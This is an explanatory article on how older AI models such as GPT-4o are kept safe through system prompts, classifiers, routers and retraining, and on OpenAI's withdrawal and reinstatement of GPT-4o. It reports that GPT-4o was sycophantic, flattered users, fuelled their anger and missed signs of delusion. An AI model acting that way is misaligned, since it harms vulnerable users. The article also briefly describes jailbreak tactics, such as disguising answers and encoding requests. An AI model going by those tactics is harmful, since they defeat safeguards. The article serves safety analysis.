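# Safety upkeep of older frontier AI models: legacy, deprecated and reinstated

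## What makes an AI model old, and how can its safeguards be updated?

Large language models are programs that answer text with text, and the companies that sell access to them replace them often. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has historically begun to phase out most models around a year after release. A company usually keeps the old model running alongside the new one for a time, because people are used to its manner and businesses have built software on it. Keeping the old model safe during that period requires newer safeguards and adversarial testing. Safeguards are measures, inside the model or around it, that make harmful output or harmful use less likely. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

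A model consists of weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, which stay exactly the same until somebody trains the model again. It becomes old only because better models appear and people discover dangers that its makers did not have in mind.

Users reach a model through the developer's own app or through an API (application programming interface). In an app such as ChatGPT, the company that makes the model controls the whole product, including the menu of models and any instructions the model reads before the user types. With an API, another firm's software sends text to the model at an address called an endpoint and puts the answer into that firm's own product. The people using that product may not know which model is answering them.

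### The vocabulary of old models

A *legacy model* is an older model still available after a newer one has replaced it. A *deprecated* model still runs, but the company has announced its shutdown. A *retired* model is one the company has withdrawn from a given product or API, and a *reinstated* model has returned to service after being withdrawn. A model can be reinstated as long as somebody keeps its weights, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The best-known reinstated model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025 with no deprecation period (Willison, 2025) and restored to paying users within days.

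Companies define terms such as "legacy" differently, and OpenAI itself uses the word in more than one sense. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of API shutdowns, "legacy" refers to models that "no longer receive updates". ChatGPT's menus used it more loosely, for older models that were still available. BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* explained that subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back in August 2025 had to turn on a setting labelled "Show legacy models". One version of OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* said that GPT-4o had left ChatGPT in February 2026, but also listed it first among the available legacy models. A "legacy" label in the API documentation therefore means that a model will get no further training, but the same label in a ChatGPT menu does not necessarily mean that.

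Other companies use these terms in their own ways. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also defines legacy models as those that will receive no more updates, yet in November 2026 its status table listed seventeen models as active, two as deprecated and none as legacy. Newer models had plainly overtaken some of the active ones. Microsoft, which sells many developers' models through its cloud, calls a model deprecated when it is closed to new customers but still open to existing ones. However, Microsoft's API returns "Deprecated" for a model that has already stopped responding to requests.

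A model can be retired from one product and remain available in another, so "retired" is unclear unless the product is named. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT's general menu on 13 February 2026, but business customers kept it inside custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) until 3 April, and the API did not change on either date.

A model's name can also cover several different sets of weights. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during its first year, all under the same name. API customers can avoid such changes by requesting a *snapshot*, a fixed, dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. They can also use an alias, a name that the company points at the newest version. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest worked this way, and Google Cloud offers similar aliases for its Gemini models. Because a snapshot's weights stay fixed, customers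 who use one get predictable behaviour but miss any safety fixes made to the weights.

### Where the safeguards sit

Some safeguards are part of the model's weights. Others are software or text that the company places around the model and can change without altering the model.

| Layer | Can a company add it to an old model without retraining? | Main cost | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | No. It changes the weights and so produces a new version | Training, then a fresh round of tests | App and API, but customers on an old snapshot do not receive it |
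| System prompt | Yes, within hours | Very little | The company's app. API developers write their own |
| Classifiers | Yes, though some types need fitting to each model | Extra computing: 23.7% in an early design, about 1% in a newer one. Some harmless requests refused | Both |
| Safety router | Yes | A check on each message. The user gets a model they did not choose | Mainly the app |
| Account monitoring and bans | Yes | Staff time, and some customers blocked in error | Both, but weaker where the company cannot tell end users apart |

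Post-training shapes how a model responds, after an earlier and much larger stage of training has taught it language. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains the pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Post-training also teaches a model to refuse some requests. Anthropic counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the baseline protections for its models.

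The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation starts, and changing it requires no training. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Companies can also add new instructions to older models' prompts. Willison recorded that Anthropic took a passage from the Claude Opus 4.5 prompt that allowed the model to insist on courtesy from abusive users, and added it to the prompts of the earlier Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

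Safeguards in a system prompt do not reach every user. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the prompt in its apps do not apply to the API. Anthropic (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 5 at 86.2% for even-handedness on political questions through the API with no added instructions, and at 95.7% in the app, where the prompt asks for even treatment of different views. System prompts do not always improve results, however. In long simulated conversations about elections, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately throughout in 93% of cases through the API but only 87% in the app.

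A classifier is a separate model that labels messages or answers, for instance as dangerous, so that the company can block them. Because it reads only text, it can protect an old model as easily as a new one. The obstacle has been computing cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get answers a model was trained to refuse) from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. In the newer design, a check that uses very little computing screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. Reading both helps because attackers had learned to disguise answers, for example by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings".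 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts the computing cost at one fortieth of that of a single large classifier reading every exchange.

Anthropic estimated the new system's overhead at roughly 1% on the traffic of Claude Opus 4, which newer models had by then replaced. Overhead that small is a poor reason to leave an old model without classifiers. But the system's first check, which takes little compute, is a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Those numbers differ from one model to the next, so a company has to fit a probe to each old model it wants to protect.

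A safety router also labels messages first, but it sends the sensitive ones to a different model instead of blocking them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* reported that in October 2025 ChatGPT was directing conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected certain other models. The old model needs no change because it never answers the sensitive messages. An API could technically use a router too, but a developer who names a snapshot has asked for that exact model, and switching models without notice could break the developer's product.

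The outermost layer of safeguards is account monitoring. Anthropic uses automated systems and human reviewers to find misuse after launch. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that API customers whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk receive an error and a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, the customer loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user, but only if the developer attaches an identifier to each user's requests, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. The guide describes these checks as applying to "GPT-5 and forward", so OpenAI may not run them on older models even if it could.

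API developers can add some of the missing safeguards themselves if they have the time and interest. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a free moderation service that scores text for unsafe content. It also advises developers to attack their own products before release and to have people review outputs where possible.

### An invented example

Suppose a company finishes training a model in 2024 and offers it in its app and, as a dated snapshot, to developers through its API. In 2025, doctors discover that a weight-loss supplement newly popular online damages the liver at doses only slightly above those on the label. The model's training data predates this discovery, so when someone asks how much to take for faster results, the model suggests a higher dose, as it might for a harmless vitamin.

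Suppose that of every hundred people who ask, sixty use the company's app and twenty-five use a diet-coaching product that a small firm built on the snapshot. Another ten use a copy that a pharmacy chain has fine-tuned (trained further) on its own data, and five reach the model through a cloud provider that operates it separately.

The company starts by adding a line about the supplement to the system prompt the same afternoon. The sixty app users now get a warning if the model follows the line. The change doesn't reach the other forty, because the coaching firm, the pharmacy and the cloud provider's customers all write their own prompts.

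Next the company trains a classifier to recognise questions about high doses of the supplement and runs it on all traffic through its own servers. This covers ninety-five of the hundred, and the other five are covered only if the cloud provider installs the classifier too. The classifier can block an answer but not improve it, and it will also block some toxicologists who have good reasons to ask.

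A router improves on that for the sixty people in the app by sending their questions to the company's 2025 model, which can explain the liver damage. Account monitoring doesn't help the dieters, because they aren't breaking any rules, but it does catch a seller who uses the API to write hundreds of advertisements recommending triple doses. If the seller uses the coaching product instead, the company may see only the coaching firm's account, and must then choose between tolerating the advertisements and cutting off all the firm's customers.

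Only retraining makes the old model itself give a good answer. The company runs new post-training, tests the result and switches the app to it, which protects the sixty people using the app. The coaching firm stays on the old snapshot until it changes the model name in its code and retests its product. The pharmacy's copy is a separate set of weights, so the pharmacy has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version. Protection for the thirty-five people using those two products therefore depends almost entirely on whether the company chooses to run its classifier on API traffic to a model it no longer promotes.

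### Why retraining changes the model people kept

Companies can retrain a current model when they learn of a new danger. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. Even if retraining is the most thorough repair, it is difficult to use on an old model because the same weights produce the model's refusals, warmth, answer length and jokes, so engineers cannot work on its safety separately.

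OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o show how widely the effects of an update can spread. The January 2025 update made the model use more emoji, and the March update made it use fewer. The April update combined several changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Changes to style can also have side effects on safety. In June 2025 OpenAI released a snapshot of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of its answers, then withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

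For someone attached to an old model's voice, a retrained version may therefore be a different model under the same name. A business would have to repeat its tests, and avoiding that work is much of the reason it stayed on a snapshot. Microsoft promises customers that a model's weights won't change once it leaves preview. A company that wants to make an old model safer and keep its users content therefore has good reason to work on the layers around the weights. These layers don't change how the model talks until they intervene, but they intervene in the most sensitive conversations, where some users care most about which model is answering.

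## Why did OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o, restore it and withdraw it again?

OpenAI gave a different reason each time. It removed GPT-4o in August 2025 to make ChatGPT simpler and brought it back because users complained. It retired the model in February 2026 because few people still chose it and newer models had some of its warmth. None of these stated reasons was about safety, although OpenAI had admitted by August 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion in users.

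| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | Released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic | Everyone. It was the default for most users |
| 28–29 April 2025 | Went back to the previous version | Everyone |
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o | Fewer and fewer people, as GPT-5 reached each account |
| 8–10 August 2025 | Promised GPT-4o to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and restored it | Plus subscribers who turned on a setting |
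| 12 August 2025 | Put GPT-4o back in the ordinary menu | All paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced its retirement | All paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT | Business, enterprise and education customers, inside custom GPTs, until 3 April |

### The flattering update of April 2025

In its release notes, OpenAI described the April update as improving memory and problem-solving, with "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responded. Users soon found that the model would praise almost anything, and some began baiting it. When one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. A week after the release, OpenAI acknowledged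 that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company linked this behaviour to mental health risks.

The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people tend to like flattery, so a test of what users like can reward it.

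In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account later, it promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat personality problems as a reason to block one. It also conceded that its release notes had included too little information and promised to announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI had returned free users to the earlier version by 29 April, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

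Restoring the earlier version undid the April changes, but GPT-4o had shown signs of trouble before them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. According to the Journal's article, the restored version dated from March and was still sycophantic. The article attributed the model's appeal to its training, in which OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o. People inside the company credited the model with large gains in daily users, so the sycophancy that worried critics was probably linked to the model's commercial success.

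### Removal and return in August 2025

On 4 August, three days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare. ChatGPT would now suggest breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI was developing tools to detect distress. It also promised new behaviour "soon" for questions about major personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner.

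On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Each account lost the old models when it received GPT-5, and existing GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5, according to the notice quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025).

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that OpenAI made the decision because the average user found a menu of models overwhelming and wanted ChatGPT to choose. He denied that cost was the motive. He also described GPT-5 as much less sycophantic, but didn't give this as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the removal as a way to simplify the menu, although it would also have moved almost all of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users to a model that the company considered less sycophantic.

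According to Turley, OpenAI had kept the old models for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, and its mistake was overlooking how many devoted users were on cheaper plans. The notice Willison quoted included no exception for Pro subscribers.

Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once. Some people had lost a tool their work depended on, and others had lost something more like a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

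On 8 August, within a day of the withdrawal, Altman promised that Plus users could keep GPT-4o, adding in a post copied by Willison (2025) that OpenAI would "watch usage" while deciding how long to offer older models. The model returned over the weekend, but Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* noted that users had to turn on the legacy-models setting to see it. On 12 August OpenAI put it back in the ordinary menu for every paid plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported Altman's pledge to give "plenty of notice" before removing it again. The next day, Heath's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* reported a similar commitment from Turley that users would be told when and how any retirement would happen.

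Turley explained GPT-4o's return to Heath by saying that a good product should serve both average users and enthusiasts, and that OpenAI needed time to find out what people valued in the model it had just judged unnecessary. If they valued its warmth, OpenAI could give GPT-5 the same quality. Commercial pressure doesn't seem to have been the reason, at least on Turley's account, because use of ChatGPT was growing after the launch. He set no end date for GPT-4o and said he would "love to keep it around" unless there was a major reason to retire it. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "screwed some things up" by assuming that almost everyone would welcome the upgrade.

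Altman and Turley restored the model even though both knew that the attachment behind the protests could be dangerous. In the post that called the sudden removal a mistake, Altman also wrote that people had used AI "in self-destructive ways" and raised the case of users who were mentally fragile and prone to delusion, as Livemint's *Sam Altman warns some ChatGPT users are using AI in ‘self-destructive ways’* (2025) reported. Turley said that people calling ChatGPT their only friend was a side effect that OpenAI had not intended and should study.

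### Safety work on the restored model

OpenAI announced no repair to GPT-4o when it brought the model back. Altman's posts of 8 and 12 August dealt with usage limits, menus and notice. The lack of an announced repair is understandable at first, since a few days is very little time to retrain and test a model, and many of the people asking for GPT-4o wanted it unchanged. It is harder to excuse over the six months that followed.

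OpenAI's model release notes contain ten entries about changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and May 2025. The last change, on 12 May, adjusted the model's system instructions so that ChatGPT would use its image generator when a user asked for a picture. The notes list no later changes to GPT-4o before its retirement, though in that period they list an update to GPT-5 Instant for people in distress and several adjustments to the tone of GPT-5.2. If the notes are complete, the GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in August 2025 was essentially the March version and remained so until February 2026.

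The notes have no separate entry for the system prompt change that OpenAI made on the last Sunday of April 2025, so the company could have changed GPT-4o's prompt again later without listing it. Turley also said in August that OpenAI had "already made some changes to the model behavior" for mental health conversations, without naming a model. An unlisted retraining is less likely, because OpenAI had promised in May to announce even subtle updates. The missing entries are therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI didn't retrain the restored GPT-4o, but weaker evidence that it didn't change the prompt.

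OpenAI put its new safety training into models other than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, described work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The update applied to ChatGPT's default model, which was no longer GPT-4o. On the same day, OpenAI extended its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to cover signs of delusion and mania and to discourage emotional reliance on the assistant. GPT-4o was still available to every paying user, and the release notes record no training to bring it up to the new standard.

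ChatGPT itself gave people who chose GPT-4o some protection. Break reminders were a feature of the product rather than the model, and by early October the safety router was passing some sensitive conversations to newer models. The paywall may have mattered more than either, because it greatly reduced the number of people exposed to GPT-4o. Free users, who had been able to use the model before August, did not get it back, as Windows Central complained in *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. However, those who sought it out and paid for it were probably more attached to it than the average user.

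When Altman took questions on a livestream in late October, those about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. He said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". But he promised, according to the Journal's article, that paying adults would keep access for now, and said he hoped OpenAI would eventually build models that people liked more.

### The announcement of January 2026

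On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February. GPT-5, whose retirement it had announced earlier, would be removed the same day. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred its conversational style. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over tone. With those improvements made and only 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o each day, the company wanted to focus on the models most people used.

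OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice, which was far better than in August but hard to call "plenty". When it announced in May 2026 that it would retire two other old models from ChatGPT, it allowed thirty days for GPT-4.5 and ninety for o3. After the August backlash, Platformer had argued that people deserved at least several months to switch models, except where there was a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI did not claim such a risk in January. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had responded by trying to build their own replacements.

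The retirement covered only the text model. ChatGPT's voice and image features use base models similar to GPT-4o's, but OpenAI treats them as separate models and left them running.

### How many people were 0.1% of users?

The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. OpenAI didn't define "users", but it presumably meant everyone who used ChatGPT, and most of them couldn't choose GPT-4o because only paying subscribers had access. Even subscribers had to select the model from a submenu for each new chat, according to the Journal's article.

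A fairer measure would count only paying users, since only they could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish that share, but it can be calculated by dividing 0.1% by the fraction of users who paid. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. If one in ten paid, it would be 1%. Both shares are small, but they are twenty and ten times the published figure. The daily count also doesn't show how many people would have used the model if OpenAI had left it easy to find.

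News outlets added a second problem when they converted the percentage into a number of people. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*, for example, reported roughly 800,000 daily users. That is 0.1% of 800 million, the approximate number of *weekly* ChatGPT users in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. But OpenAI's percentage was daily, and fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week. If OpenAI was counting a share of daily users, 800,000 is too high. If half the weekly users appeared on a typical day, the number choosing GPT-4o would be about 400,000.

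The number who relied on the model could still have been higher than that, because many people don't use ChatGPT every day. For example, if each person who used GPT-4o chose it on two days out of seven, 400,000 people a day would mean 1.4 million over a week. These inputs are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can make a much better estimate without the company's own counts. The Journal's wording, that 0.1% "could amount to hundreds of thousands of people", is about as precise as the evidence allows.

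A small share of users can also matter for safety. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people by The Decoder's calculation. OpenAI considered conversations like theirs important enough to retrain its default model. A 0.1% share of users may be a sensible threshold for dropping a product, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the product can do.

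### The reason OpenAI did not announce

The Journal reported another reason. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were withdrawing GPT-4o partly because the company found the model's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The sources were anonymous, but their account was specific and fits what Altman had said publicly in October.

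The Journal reported that officials found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, and that this was part of the reason for withdrawing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarised the Journal's report in stronger terms, saying that OpenAI "was unable to contain" the model's harmful effects on vulnerable users, but this wording isn't additional evidence. Lawyers suing OpenAI over users' deaths and breakdowns believed that their cases had pushed the company to act, but they had an obvious interest in saying so.

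Some facts support OpenAI's official explanation. Altman had said from the first day of the reversal that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed. OpenAI also removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, though neither had drawn similar accusations, so it was evidently willing to retire old models for ordinary reasons.

Low use seems to have been only part of the reason. OpenAI kept o3 and GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT for months longer, though it also cited limited usage when it announced their retirement. GPT-4o had a worse safety reputation than either. On the day it was removed, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

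Both explanations are probably true. Low use made it easier to withdraw a model that some officials already wanted gone, and OpenAI could offer warmer successors to the people who would miss it. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through the API, which suggests that any safety concern was mainly about people confiding in ChatGPT, or that the company was less willing to disrupt its business customers. If the Journal's sources were right, OpenAI still found GPT-4o hard to contain after its router had been sending some of the most sensitive conversations to other models for several months.

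## How did ChatGPT move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to newer models?

In September 2025, OpenAI's safety router began diverting sensitive messages from GPT-4o to newer models, which kept GPT-4o out of some of the conversations it was most likely to handle badly. The router's effectiveness depended on how accurately it detected sensitive messages, and OpenAI has not published that accuracy. Many users resented getting answers from a model they hadn't picked.

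### The path of a single message

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast chat model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI then used the same routing mechanism for safety.

Suppose a subscriber has selected GPT-4o to help with a novel. They ask for a funnier second chapter, the detector finds nothing sensitive, and GPT-4o answers. Next they write that they can't see a reason to keep going. They could mean the book or their life, but the detector has to classify the message as sensitive or not. If it flags the message, a newer model replies in the same conversation. The subscriber then asks for a list of possible titles, the detector finds nothing sensitive, and GPT-4o answers again.

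Turley confirmed that switching worked message by message and was temporary, so GPT-4o could be answering again one message after somebody had mentioned suicide. The other model's careful answer may still help a little, because GPT-4o reads the earlier conversation each time it replies and builds on it.

OpenAI has said little about the detector. It described the router as responding to "conversation context", which suggests that the detector reads more than the latest message. The phrase doesn't indicate how much more it reads, or how strong a signal has to be before ChatGPT switches models.

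### From "acute distress" to "sensitive and emotional topics"

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the person had first selected. The post covered this plan only briefly and was mostly about parental controls and medical advisers.

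OpenAI doesn't seem to have told users when the switching began. *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025) quotes a user who dates it to the night of 25–26 September, when people noticed that a different model was answering while the menu still showed the one they had selected. On 27 September, a user on X published evidence from ChatGPT's telemetry, the technical data attached to each reply. The data included the name of a model, "gpt-5-chat-safety", that OpenAI had never announced.

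Turley said the next day, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for extra care. Such topics include far more than acute distress. Someone whose dog has just died, for example, is having an emotional conversation but probably isn't in danger. The Decoder described the change as an expansion of the original plan, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be before the model changed.

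On 3 October OpenAI switched to sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, its fast chat model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. The main reason was speed. According to OpenAI, retraining had made GPT-5 Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking at handling such questions. In the release note, OpenAI went back to giving "acute distress" as its example, but it didn't say whether it had made the detector less sensitive.

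### What the newer models had learned

The router sent sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to models with training that GPT-4o had never had. In September, OpenAI justified this by citing *deliberative alignment*, a method it uses for reasoning models. An ordinary chat model has to start answering immediately, and it has learned what to refuse only indirectly, from many examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that the newer method teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering.

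The training starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has had no safety training. OpenAI puts the relevant rules into the system prompt, collects answers in which the model reasons about those rules, and then deletes the rules from the prompts. Training on these examples teaches the model to recall the rules when they aren't in the prompt. The final stage is reinforcement learning, in which another model with access to the rules scores the answers.

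In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a payment method that the police couldn't trace, writing the request in a simple letter-substitution code. The reasoning model o1 decoded the text, identified the code as a trick, and compared the request with the rules before refusing. OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o without refusing more harmless questions.

OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a newer method, *safe completions*, which changes what a model does once it has recognised a risky request. Older training taught models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse, but the sorting depends heavily on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but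 refused outright when a request for the same facts was worded slightly more suspiciously.

Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of guessing at the user's intent. For each answer, one score *s* measures safety and another, *h*, measures helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer earns a high reward only if it does well on both. Helpfulness can be indirect, so a model can also score well by declining part of a request and offering something that serves the person's underlying needs.

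OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. Suppose the user asks for tips on staying awake at the wheel. The scores here are invented, and the reward is their product. A list of good tips might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the danger of driving without sleep and suggests ways to rest might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the third answer.

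Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They also found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins, and its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. However, the reviewers saw only questions about illicit behaviour, and the wider automated tests covered illicit, sexual, hateful and privacy-related requests. None of these tests measured how the models treat a person in distress, and the baseline was o3 rather than GPT-4o, so the case for sending distressed users to GPT-5 needs other evidence.

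Tests that OpenAI introduced with the October retraining give more direct evidence. The scores below, from the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), are the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Test | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 46.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
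| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 95.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 97.9% | 85.8% | 94.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 97.4% | 68.3% | 85.0% |

OpenAI built the distress tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a score of 46.6% doesn't mean that GPT-5 Thinking failed half the time in ordinary use. But if the September router was sending messages to GPT-5 Thinking, people with signs of delusion were reaching a model that handled delusion poorly. The October change was a large improvement for them. It may have been slightly worse for conversations about self-harm, because GPT-5 Thinking scored higher on both tests and was harder to jailbreak.

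The smaller differences aren't reliable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two weeks earlier, shows GPT-5 Instant's score on self-harm intent rising from 87.4% to 93.3% with the October update, but the later document shows no change. Both documents show a very large gain for delusion and mania. Some of that gain was to be expected, since OpenAI had trained the model towards the same definition of a good answer that the test used.

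After 3 October, GPT-4o's users mostly no longer got the benefit that OpenAI had first advertised. GPT-5 Instant was a fast chat model whose advantage came from targeted training on distress rather than from long reasoning about safety rules. A router also needs upkeep, because the newest model isn't always the best one to route to. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November, scored 88.3% on the test for delusion and mania, somewhat below the October model it replaced. OpenAI said it might use "routing to specific safer models" if real conversations showed a problem.

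### How many diverted messages were real emergencies?

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms when its target is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in every million, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Assume that the detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of all the others. It then diverts 450 of the 500 real cases and misses 50. But it also diverts 1% of the remaining 999,500 messages, or 9,995. Of the 10,445 diverted messages, only about 4% are real cases. Cutting the false alarms changes the result a great deal:

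| Assumed false-alarm rate | Real cases diverted | Other messages diverted | Share of diverted messages that are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |

The detection rate and the false-alarm rates are illustrative assumptions. The 0.05% is OpenAI's estimate for all ChatGPT traffic, not for GPT-4o specifically, and GPT-4o users may well have talked about their feelings more than the average user did. If suicidal messages were five times as common among them, the same detector with 1% false alarms would divert 2,250 real cases and 9,975 others, so about 18% of the diverted messages would be real cases.

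Counting only suicidal messages also slightly understates how often the router would be right, since OpenAI wanted it to catch other kinds of distress too. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.03% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some messages fall into more than one group, so the three groups together make up at most 0.09% of messages. Under the original assumptions, a detector looking for all three would be right about 7% of the messages it flagged.

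This arithmetic helps explain the complaints of autumn 2025. Most people who felt that ChatGPT had diverted them for no good reason could have been right, even if OpenAI had built a fairly accurate detector. Many valid complaints on a forum therefore don't prove that the detector was bad.

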